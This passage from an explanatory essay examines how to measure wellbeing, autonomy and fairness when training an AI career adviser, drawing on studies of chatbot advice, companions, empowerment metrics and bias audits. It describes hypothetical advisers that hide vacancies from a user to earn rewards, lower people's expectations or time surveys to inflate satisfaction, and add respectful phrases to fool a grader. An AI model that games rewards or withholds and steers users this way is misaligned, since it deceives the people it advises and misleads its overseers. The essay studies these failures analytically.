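*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports the experiment closest to the career adviser example. The researchers randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to 20-minute conversations with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a comparison group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Among those who had discussed careers, about 65 percent said so.

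The advice did not make them measurably better off than the people who had talked about hobbies. Right after the conversation, their combined wellbeing score was 0.09 lower than the hobby group's. At the follow-up, the difference was −0.02, with a 95 percent interval from −0.07 to 0.04. Both groups had talked to a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether either conversation was better than none. A few weeks is also too short for most career advice to produce results.

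People who followed the advice rated it about one point higher, on a five-point scale, for making them feel better. The difference was the same for people who followed advice about their hobbies. Nobody had randomly assigned people to follow advice, and those who followed it may have been more ready to make changes anyway. If the career company asked only its own users whether its advice had helped, it could mistake these higher ratings for a benefit of the adviser.

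*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) separated momentary feelings from longer-term wellbeing. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning warm, personal and eager to build a bond. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to different versions, which they talked to briefly every weekday for a month.

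The relationship-seeking versions improved mood after a conversation by 2.5 percentage points more than the colder ones. Participants also found them more engaging, by 11 points in the first session, falling to 4 by the twentieth. After the month, the two sets of versions did not differ detectably in their effects on emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. The estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which would be −0.1 to 0.1 on a 0 to 10 scale with a standard deviation of 2. Kirk and colleagues achieved this precision with far fewer than 12,600 people because they combined several questionnaires and adjusted for each person's starting level.

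About 23 percent of participants also came to want more of the chatbot while liking it less, in that they became sadder about ending their conversations but enjoyed them less. The researchers estimated that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one. A company that measured demand for its chatbot would have counted this pattern as a good result.

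*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial that researchers from OpenAI and MIT ran with 981 people. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and topic (personal, non-personal or freely chosen). The main outcomes were loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

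People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, with a coefficient of 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4. People who used either voice were slightly less lonely than those who used text. But these estimates adjust for how long people used the chatbot, which the conditions affected. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day and engaging-voice users 6.16. Adjusting for something the treatment changed can remove part of its effect or introduce bias, so these results are weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the randomised groups.

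In the trial, people who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end, even after adjusting for how they scored at the start. Participants chose how long to talk, so this is only a correlation. Average loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

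It can also be unclear whether an effect is good or bad. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial in which people reflected on their careers either with a GPT-4o agent or in a journal. Those who used the agent ended up less committed to their career plans, which might be very useful for someone with a poor plan but a loss for someone with a good one.

### AI companions and loneliness

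Research on AI companions has mostly followed people who already use them. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025, since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. Only 11.8 percent gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51 percent described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner".

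In a survey by Zhang and colleagues, people who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing than other users (coefficient −0.48, interval −0.70 to −0.25), although more intensive use in general went with higher wellbeing. The survey took place once and did not assign people to different kinds of use, so it shows only correlation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that using chatbots for companionship may make people less happy, or that unhappy people may turn to chatbots for companionship.

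Stanford's August 2026 account of the study, *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users*, reports that confiding in chatbots made some people feel worse, which a single survey can't establish. It also reports that intensive use went with poor wellbeing among people with small social networks, but in the paper's regression, the positive association between intensive use and wellbeing was stronger for people with smaller networks.

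Following people over time gives better evidence about the direction of the effect. For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Earlier use did not directly predict later wellbeing. People still heavily engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person and reported lower wellbeing. The researchers suggest that chatbots displace human company, but they measured chatbot engagement, time with others and wellbeing in the same survey, so people who had lost touch with their friends might have turned to chatbots afterwards. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants were also missing from the second survey.

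*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a separate 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. The study, which was also observational, found that lonely people were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and that doing so may have made them lonelier over time. The randomised trials have so far found small or undetectable effects on wellbeing after a month or less, but they mostly involved ordinary adults and a few minutes of use a day, so they don't rule out serious harm to heavy or vulnerable users.

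### Momentary feeling and how a life goes

The five tests give different results for how people feel in the moment and how their lives are going:

| Test | Momentary feeling | How a life is going |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | Yes, if people answer a prompt | Partly, since a survey records a person's judgement but not every objective good |
| In time | Minutes to a day | Months to decades |
| Attributable | Yes, on average, in a randomised trial | On average, in large trials that last long enough |
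| Agreed meaning | Mostly, though people use scales differently | No, since theories of wellbeing can rank the same two lives differently |
| Accurate once rewarded | Partly, since an agent can cheer people up just before they answer | Doubtful, if the agent can influence expectations or the survey |

Momentary feeling does better on most of the tests. But in Kirk and colleagues' trial, rewarding good mood after each conversation would have favoured the relationship-seeking versions, even though they brought no detectable benefit after a month. Momentary feelings are part of wellbeing on most accounts and all of it for a hedonist, but the reward would cover only the few minutes around each conversation, and a hedonist cares about every hour of a person's life.

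One response to the disagreement about meaning is to let users decide. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that people and communities should choose what an AI system helps them pursue, because a system that imposes one idea of a good life risks paternalism. The bookkeeper might choose work she is proud of, and another user might choose pleasant evenings. The company would then know what to ask each of them, but when choosing between two advisers, it would still have to decide how to compare a gain for one user with a loss for the other.

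An AI adviser rewarded for users' reported life satisfaction could raise the score by asking them to rate their lives just after a job offer. The company can prevent this by having someone else run the survey on dates fixed in advance. It is harder to stop the adviser from lowering people's expectations. Helping someone accept that she will never be a surgeon may be good advice, but persuading her to expect little from any job could raise her score just as much.

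## Autonomy and the choices people could have made

An AI adviser that raises the bookkeeper's satisfaction by lowering her expectations may also leave her with less say in how her life goes. Autonomy, which roughly means running one's own life, is a separate outcome from wellbeing and is harder to observe, because it depends on what people could have done and why they chose as they did.

### Options, reasons and endorsement

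Philosophers have understood autonomy in several ways, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* points out. In one sense, a person is autonomous if she has real options, such as several jobs she could actually get, and in another, if she chooses based on her own reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describe a version of the second sense in which she critically evaluates the norms she meets and then decides by independent reflection.

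Autonomy can also mean that a person endorses her choice on reflection, an idea philosophers have developed from Harry Frankfurt's work. On this view, a smoker who wishes he didn't want cigarettes lacks autonomy when he lights one, because he doesn't endorse the desire he is acting on.

A person can be autonomous in one of these senses but not in another. Someone who joins a monastery after years of thought has chosen for his own reasons, but he has left himself few options. Someone with eight job offers who takes the one her father insists on has plenty of options but may not be choosing for her own reasons.

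Endorsement is the easiest of these to ask about in a survey, but the answers can be misleading. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* gives the example of a woman whose society has taught her that women should be subordinate to men. On reflection, she thinks she leads a good life and approves of being submissive. She still seems to lack autonomy, because she has never critically examined the values behind her approval. Asking whether she also endorses those values raises the same question about the values she uses to judge them.

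### What people do and what they are able to do

The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes between a person's functionings and her capability. Her functionings are the things she actually does or is, such as having a job or being well fed. Her capability is the range of functionings she could achieve. In Sen's example, a person who fasts and a person who starves eat equally little. A record of their meals would not show that only the person who fasts could have eaten.

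Asking people whether they are satisfied doesn't solve this problem, because people may stop wanting what they can't have. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference. Jon Elster compares it to the fox in the fable that can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Sen worried that people in lasting poverty may report contentment because they have learned to want little. If nursing colleges turn the bookkeeper down and she then decides she never liked hospitals, her satisfaction with office work is weak evidence that she would have chosen it.

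### Two users and eight vacancies

Suppose eight vacancies would suit each of two users, Maria and Joan. The adviser describes all eight to Maria, who thinks them over for a month and applies to be a payroll manager. It tells Joan about only two, hiding the other six because those employers are slow to make offers and the company rewards it for offers. A month later, Joan applies for the same kind of job at another branch of the same firm. Both women click on one vacancy, get the job, earn the same salary and thank the adviser. A year later, both rate their lives at 8 out of 10.

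The adviser earns the same reward from both users, and if hiding slow employers brings offers sooner on average, training will favour hiding them. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), which proposes ways to evaluate whether an agent preserves people's agency, warns against using user satisfaction to measure this. A system can complete its task and still fail the user by hiding important trade-offs.

Joan might have chosen the payroll job anyway, in which case hiding the vacancies didn't change her career. Shortlists can be useful, since few people want to read about every job in the city. If Joan had asked for the two jobs most likely to produce a quick offer, she would have narrowed her options for her own reasons. But she didn't ask for a shortlist, and she believes there were only two jobs available.

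### Measuring options in bits

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent can influence what happens next. We can use it to quantify the difference between the two users. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct futures the agent can bring about, so each bit represents one free choice between two alternatives. Assuming that both women would get any job they applied for, Maria has log₂ 8 = 3 bits and Joan has log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

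When results are uncertain, the formula is

empowerment = max [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)],

where *A* is the person's action and *S* is the state she ends up in. *H*(*S*) is an observer's uncertainty about where she will end up, and *H*(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows what she did. The difference between them, called mutual information, shows how much her action matters. The maximum is over all the ways she might choose among her actions, so the formula measures the influence she could have, whether or not she uses it.

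Suppose the adviser mixes up Joan's instructions one time in ten and sends her application to the wrong one of the two employers. Her empowerment falls from 1 bit to about 0.53. If the adviser ignored her and picked an employer at random, her empowerment would be zero, although she would still get one of the two jobs.

Extra options don't empower a person if they don't lead anywhere new. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) give the example of a robot that controls four doors. One door is too small for the person to get through and two others lead to the same place. She can therefore reach only two places, and opening all four doors empowers her no more than opening one usable door to each.

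The company can't calculate empowerment from what its users did, because it also needs to know what would have happened if they had acted differently. In Joan's case, if the company had kept both lists, it could compare the vacancies the adviser found with the ones the adviser showed her.

### Training agents to empower people

An agent that tries to increase someone's empowerment doesn't need to know what she wants. Du and colleagues tested this with a simulated person in the middle of a grid, who had blocks on all four sides and a goal somewhere on the grid. A robot could move the blocks, and one version of it inferred the goal from the person's movements. When this robot considered only two possible goals and one was right, the person reached the goal in every trial, in an average of 2.6 steps. When neither was right, the person succeeded only 55 percent of the time, because the robot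 sometimes put a block on the true goal. With a robot that maximised empowerment, the person reached the goal every time but took 4.8 steps on average.

Empowerment is hard to calculate in larger problems. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses a simpler quantity called *effective empowerment*, which is the mutual information between the actions a person tends to take and what happens afterwards. Calculating it doesn't require searching for the maximum.

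Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a language model that suggests code. They reasoned that programmers exert little influence when they write predictable text, so they trained the assistant to write the predictable parts and stop where a language model becomes unsure what comes next, leaving the decision to the programmer. In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a baseline 78 percent of the time and deleted 26 percent fewer of the characters they had accepted.

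The method works for code because programmers usually don't mind handing over the predictable parts. That may not be true of careers. If most bookkeepers stay in office work, another office job is the predictable next step, and an adviser trained this way might choose one for a bookkeeper without asking.

### Worthless options, manipulation and other people

Empowerment counts every distinct future equally, including ones nobody cares about. If the adviser let Joan choose among 1,024 fonts for her CV, she would gain 10 bits of empowerment, far more than Maria gets from eight jobs. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an assistant maximising empowerment can prefer an interface that gives people influence over irrelevant details to one that lets them attain every goal they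 might have.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed that AI agents should increase people's power to pursue diverse goals. Their later version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), draws on Sen's idea of capability. With the setting they recommend, a person's power is

log₂ (*C*₁² + *C*₂² + … + *C*ₙ²),

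where each *C* is her chance of attaining one of the goals she might have, if she pursued it, with a discount for delay. If the goals are the eight jobs and Maria is sure to get whichever she wants without delay, she still has 3 bits. If she has only an even chance at each job, she has log₂ (8 × ¼) = 1 bit, the same as Joan with her two certainties.

The fonts no longer count unless one of the listed goals concerns them, but someone has to write the list. The measure also accounts for people's limits. A user who faces hundreds of vacancies is less likely to find the one she wants, so beyond some point, more options reduce her power.

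Manipulation is harder to detect. If the adviser shows Joan all eight jobs but persuades her that only payroll work is respectable, she still has 3 bits of empowerment, because she could apply for any of them. Her effective empowerment would fall to zero if she became certain to choose payroll, but it would also be zero for someone who had always wanted payroll work.

Heitzig and Potham's measure can detect some false beliefs. If the adviser convinces Joan that no hospital would interview her, she won't apply to one even if she wants to work at one, so her chance of attaining that goal falls. However, Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that an agent with their objective might mislead people about how others will behave, in situations where accurate beliefs would make goals harder to attain.

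*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) measures how much of what she originally wanted a person can still get through her own choices as she comes to rely on an AI's advice. It leaves changes in her aims to future work, and accounting for them would be difficult. If the company judged the bookkeeper's options by what she wanted at the start, it would undervalue a love of nursing she later discovered for herself. Using what she wants now would avoid this, but the company wouldn't notice if the adviser had talked her into wanting less.

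Empowering one person can also take options away from others. An adviser that books every interview slot for its users leaves none for anyone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (*When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, 2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an AI assistant on a small grid with movable boxes. They compared the bystander's effective empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random.

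An assistant trained to maximise the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's influence in 27 to 56 percent of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. An assistant trained to infer and pursue the user's goal did so in 49 to 96 percent, with the highest figure occurring when it could freeze the bystander in place. Empowerment was therefore the less harmful objective in these simulations, though it still often hurt the bystander. When the objective also included the bystander's empowerment, that empowerment rose in about half of the layouts where it had fallen, but the user reached fewer goals.

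Heitzig and Potham would give the most weight to whoever has the least power. At one setting of their formula, reducing a person from two options to one outweighs any gain to another person who also started with two. They admit this may seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to the idea that everyone has some minimal rights.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for threats to autonomy in real conversations with the chatbot Claude. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The paper defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Having few options doesn't make someone disempowered under this definition, so even a prisoner can be empowered.

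Someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A conversation has this potential if, for example, Claude confirms a delusion, tells a user whether she is a good person, or makes her personal decisions for her. The researchers took 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 and used one Claude model to screen out irrelevant ones, such as coding help. A stronger Claude model then rated the potential in the rest from none to severe and looked for signs that disempowerment had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written for her.

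| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Actions have a slightly higher rate in the last column because it includes cases of moderate potential. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1 percent of those about education and careers, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. Even so, careers were the second most common subject, after personal relationships, when users handed over their decisions or actions to Claude.

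These rates are rough. In tests, over 95 percent of the model's ratings came within one level of a human's, but measuring rare events requires greater accuracy. If the model wrongly gave one harmless conversation in 2,000 a severe rating for distorted beliefs, about two-thirds of the severe cases it reported would be mistakes. But the researchers probably also missed many cases of actual harm, because they could detect regret only if a user expressed it in the same conversation. A model reading Joan's transcript also couldn't detect the six vacancies that the adviser left out.

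Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 other conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. Conversations that put users' autonomy at moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when there were signs that users had actually acted against their values or taken on value judgements that weren't their own. But it was still above average when users had come to believe something false. People who rate conversations may not be typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Still, training an adviser on these ratings would do little to discourage it from misleading people.

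The researchers also tested a reward model like those used to train Claude. They created 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, had Claude write 32 replies to each, and let the reward model pick the best. The replies it picked were disempowering about as often as Claude's replies in general. Training on this reward would probably not make the problem much worse, but it wouldn't fix it either.

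### Applying the five tests to autonomy

| Test | Real options | Choosing by one's own reasons | Endorsement on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | Yes, if the company records what the adviser leaves out | Partly, in transcripts | Yes, if someone asks |
| In time | Immediately | Minutes to years, since regret may come late | Months to years |
| Attributable | Yes, if the company varies what it shows at random | On average, in an experiment | On average, in an experiment |
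| Agreed meaning | Partly, since people disagree about which options matter | No, since people disagree about what makes a reason one's own | Partly, since people disagree about whether endorsement is enough |
| Accurate once rewarded | Not if the agent can add worthless options | Doubtful, since an agent can learn to sound respectful | Not if the agent can change people's values |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that there is no agreed definition of autonomy in people's interactions with AI, and that limited access to real conversations hinders independent research. Access improved slightly in spring 2026, when Anthropic let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of how people use Claude.

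Companies can best measure the options people really had, especially when they control which options people see. The career company could show the full list of vacancies to one user in fifty, chosen at random. If 40 percent of those users picked a job that the adviser would have hidden, about 40 percent of the others would probably have chosen differently too. The company still wouldn't know whether Joan was one of them, but it would know that hiding vacancies affected users' choices.

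It is harder to reward an adviser for letting people choose based on their own reasons. The model that Sharma and colleagues used to grade replies sometimes rated identical advice differently because one reply added a phrase such as "but you know best". An adviser rewarded by that grader could learn to add the phrase and keep steering people.

Successful manipulation also changes whether the victim says she endorses her choice. If the adviser wears down Joan's confidence until payroll work is all she wants, she will sincerely say that she chose well. If the company later told her about the six hidden vacancies and asked again, she might change her answer. But if the adviser has changed her values, she will judge what it did by her new values and may approve of the manipulation too.

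## Fairness and the comparisons it requires

Joan believed only two jobs were available because the adviser told her about only two. If it regularly showed two vacancies to women and eight to men, her conversation would have looked the same. Fairness between groups depends on the pattern of decisions across users, which one user's history can't reveal.

### The same question from a man and a woman

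In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) tested whether language models give men and women different advice about what to ask for in job negotiations. In the larger of two experiments, they sent 80,000 queries to four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The candidates differed only in their first names and pronouns. Every model recommended a higher target salary for men. The gap was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915.

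The models also ranked 25 things a candidate might negotiate. They tended to rank remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation help higher for men, although the queries included no information about family or preferences. The more strongly a separate group of 500 US adults associated an item with caregiving, the more the models favoured it for women (rank correlation 0.71).

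A woman who receives this advice has little reason to object, because asking for parental leave is often sensible. Born and colleagues describe an "asymmetry of observability", in which an employer can compare the terms it offers men and women, but a candidate can't see what an identical man was told. She could ask again under a man's name, but a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a single comparison would show little. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) repeated each request for salary advice 30 times and found that models suggested lower salaries for women and for some ethnic groups. The same models showed little bias when they answered test questions, so a company that had tried its adviser only on those questions might have concluded that it was fair. When the models graded other people's answers, the significant differences favoured women, whose answers they marked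 correct more often.

The company can investigate this much more easily than its users can, because it can rerun thousands of old conversations with the names changed and compare the advice. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that researchers can replay an AI system on past cases but can't find out how a human loan officer would have decided the same case under different conditions. Replaying Joan's conversation under the name John would show what advice John would have received, but not how either of them would have fared.

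One objection is that the models may be predicting what men and women want, since women may on average care more about flexible hours. Born and colleagues reply that applying a group average to someone who has said nothing about her own preferences is discrimination even if the average is right. They add that workplaces and expected caregiving duties shape those preferences. People who agree on the audit's results can still disagree about this, and querying the models further would not settle it. The audit also didn't test whether users follow the advice, so the advice's effect on their pay is unknown.

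### Rates that cannot all be equal

If the company knows which groups its users belong to, it can count how often the adviser encourages each group to retrain, but not how many people in each group would have succeeded if they had tried. Even if it had both counts, it would still have to decide which rates ought to be equal.

Suppose the company somehow knows who would qualify as a nurse. Among younger users who ask about nursing, 50 percent would qualify, and among older users, 20 percent. The adviser encourages the people it predicts will qualify. Its predictions of success are right 80 percent of the time in both groups, and it misses 20 percent of those who would qualify in both groups. For 1,000 users of each kind, the results are:

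| | Younger users | Older users |
|---|---|---|
| Would qualify | 500 | 200 |
| Would qualify, and the adviser encourages them | 400 | 160 |
| Would not qualify, but the adviser encourages them | 100 | 40 |
| Share of encouraged users who would qualify | 80% | 80% |
| Share of those who would qualify that the adviser misses | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those who would not qualify that the adviser encourages | 20% | 5% |

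The last row is the false positive rate. A younger user who would fail the course is four times as likely as an older one to receive mistaken encouragement, even though the adviser seems to treat the groups equally by the other two measures. This follows from an equation in Chouldechova (2017), *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. If *p* is the share of a group that would succeed, *v* is the share of positive predictions that are right, and *m* is the share of successes that the predictor misses, then

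false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*).

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for younger users and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for older users. If *v* and *m* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the false positive rates must also differ, unless the predictor makes no false positives.

The company could reduce the younger group's rate to 5 percent, but if 80 percent of its predictions of success were still right, it could encourage only 125 younger users and would miss 400 of the 500 who would qualify. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) makes the general point that when groups succeed at different rates, two of these measures can be equal across groups only if the third differs.

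Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The tool's maker replied that high-risk ratings were about equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended, so a tool whose high-risk ratings were equally accurate for both groups had to make at least one kind of error more often in one group.

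Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. Their first condition is that scores are calibrated within each group, so that about 70 percent of the people in each group who score 70 percent succeed. The second is that people who succeed have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who fail do too. All three can hold only if the groups succeed at equal rates or the available information predicts every case perfectly. They can hold approximately only if one of those situations is close to true. The theorem applies to any method of scoring, so a human adviser would face the same conflict.

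### Replies to the impossibility results

Some people reply that a given decision rarely calls for all of these measures. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that only leads to a second look. When a court decides whom to detain, equal false positive rates matter because each false positive is someone detained who would not have offended. When a doctor applies one threshold to a clinical score, the score has to be calibrated.

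This helps when one kind of mistake is clearly worse. But if the career adviser wrongly encourages someone, she might go two years without a salary, and if it wrongly discourages her, she might miss a career she would have loved. People who weigh these mistakes differently will want the company to equalise different error rates.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that false positive rates are a poor measure of fairness because they depend on who is in each group. Suppose another 500 younger users with no chance of qualifying ask about nursing, and the adviser discourages them all. The younger group's false positive rate falls from 20 to 10 percent, even though the adviser treats everyone else as before.

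The same paper warns that calibration does not rule out discrimination either. If the adviser gave every older user a score of 20 percent, its scores would be perfectly calibrated, but it would ignore everything that distinguishes the 200 who would qualify from the rest.

Changing the success rates can also reduce the conflict. If older users fail mainly because courses require full-time attendance, evening courses might bring their success rate closer to 50 percent. That would help them more than any adjustment to the predictions, but the adviser can only recommend courses that already exist.

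Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The theorems support that view because they show which combinations of rates are possible but give no reason to prefer one over another.

### Careers that nobody tried

In practice, the company doesn't know who would have qualified. It sees results mainly from people the adviser encouraged, because most of the others never enrol. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, a term D'Amour credits to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and others. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in courts. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have turned up for court if released.

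D'Amour ran into the problem while advising a company that made very small loans. When an AI system would have refused a loan that a human officer had approved, the repayment record showed who was right. But if the officer had refused a loan that the system would have approved, there was no repayment record because the loan was never made.

Suppose the adviser encourages 200 of 1,000 older users to retrain, and 160 of them qualify. A proposed new version would encourage the same 200 and 300 more. Its success rate could be anywhere from 32 percent (160 of 500), if none of the extra 300 would qualify, to 92 percent (460 of 500), if all of them would. Ten more years of records from the old version would not narrow this range, because the old version would keep discouraging people like those 300. D'Amour explains that a randomised trial can measure the difference in accuracy between two systems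 that are both in use, even though many outcomes remain hidden. A trial can give only a range for a system whose recommendations have been made just on paper.

This affects some fairness measures more than others. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that a decision-maker can compare the share of each group it accepts without knowing any outcomes. To compare error rates, it has to predict the missing outcomes, and those predictions may be wrong. If the older users who enrolled were unusually determined, a model trained on their results will be too optimistic about older users who didn't enroll. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that when past decisions depended on information missing from the records, the data can generally narrow the range of possible trade-offs between fairness and accuracy but can't determine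 the trade-off exactly.

Selective labels also make some mistakes last longer than others. If the adviser is too optimistic about older users, it encourages many who then drop out, and the company discovers the mistake. If it is too pessimistic, it discourages them and gets few results that could prove it wrong. Its advice may also change who asks, because older users who keep hearing that nursing is unrealistic may stop asking about it. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies decision-makers who see outcomes only for the people they accept and whose decisions also change the population they face next.

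The company could get the missing results by encouraging a few randomly chosen people to retrain when it would normally discourage them, ideally borderline cases who have agreed to take part. Some of them would probably fail a course they would otherwise have avoided. With permission, the company could also check how users who retrained against its advice did, but they may be more confident or better prepared than those who followed the advice.

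### Health costs as a stand-in for health needs

Even complete records can mislead if they measure the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. By industry estimates, tools of this kind covered about 200 million people a year. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. At the hospital in the study, patients with predicted costs above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments.

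The algorithm did not use race, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But at the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Among people with the same number of illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers to getting care, lower trust and discrimination by doctors could all contribute to this gap. The algorithm therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were, even though it predicted their costs accurately.

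The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatic enrolments from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The researchers also trained new algorithms on the same kind of data to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted cost, and 26.7 percent when it predicted active chronic illness. The manufacturer of the original algorithm then confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it tried a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients with the same score by 84 percent.

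More information about each patient would not necessarily have fixed the original algorithm. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) questions whether adding information always helps when the target is biased. For example, if patients who live far from a hospital get less care, an algorithm that uses distance will predict their costs more accurately and rank them even lower for extra help.

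Salary could mislead the career adviser in the same way. Suppose it recommends retraining whenever it predicts a raise of at least $5,000, and employers pay immigrant nurses less for the same work. It will recommend nursing to fewer immigrants, even though its salary predictions may be accurate for every group. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the bias because they had diagnoses and laboratory tests as well as bills. The company would also need a second measure, such as whether users qualified and kept their jobs.

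### Fair decisions that do harm later

A rule that treats groups equally at the time of a decision can still leave one of them worse off. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, showed this with a model of a bank. In their simulation, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. If she repays with probability *p*, the average change is

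75*p* − 150(1 − *p*) = 225*p* − 150,

so a loan helps her on average only if *p* is above two-thirds. If the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it profits only when *p* is above 80 percent. Left to itself, it therefore lends only to people whose scores should rise.

Suppose a disadvantaged group has 100 people, of whom 20 have a 90 percent chance of repaying and 80 have a 50 percent chance. The bank would choose to lend only to the 20, who would gain 52.5 points each on average, or 1,050 in total. If a rule requiring equal lending rates across groups led it to lend to 50 of the others as well, those 50 would lose 37.5 points each on average, or 1,875 in total. The group's average score would then fall by about 8 points instead of rising by about 10.

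Liu and colleagues ran their simulation on 301,536 real credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what it earned on a repaid loan, equal lending rates lowered the average score of black borrowers, but equalising lending rates only among people who would repay did not. When a default cost ten times as much, neither rule lowered the average.

Equal lending rates can also help a group, particularly one whose members the bank underestimates. The model assumes that refusing someone a loan leaves her score unchanged on average, so it may understate the harm of lending too little. The result shows that a fairness rule can cause harm, but doesn't show that it usually will.

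In the nursing example, the adviser encourages half of younger users and a fifth of older ones. If the company required it to encourage half of both groups, the adviser would send 500 older users to nursing courses, and at least 300 would fail to qualify. Yet the share of each group encouraged is the easiest fairness measure to reward, because the company can calculate it the same day without knowing any outcomes.

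Liu and colleagues suggest that an institution could instead try to improve the disadvantaged group's outcomes directly, while limiting how much profit it gives up. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) describes such a delayed effect as a reward an agent receives after acting. This reward would be grounded, but somebody would have to measure the effect or predict it well, and a credit score is only a proxy for how borrowers are doing.

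### Applying the five tests to fairness

| Test | Fairness between groups | Would more data help? |
|---|---|---|
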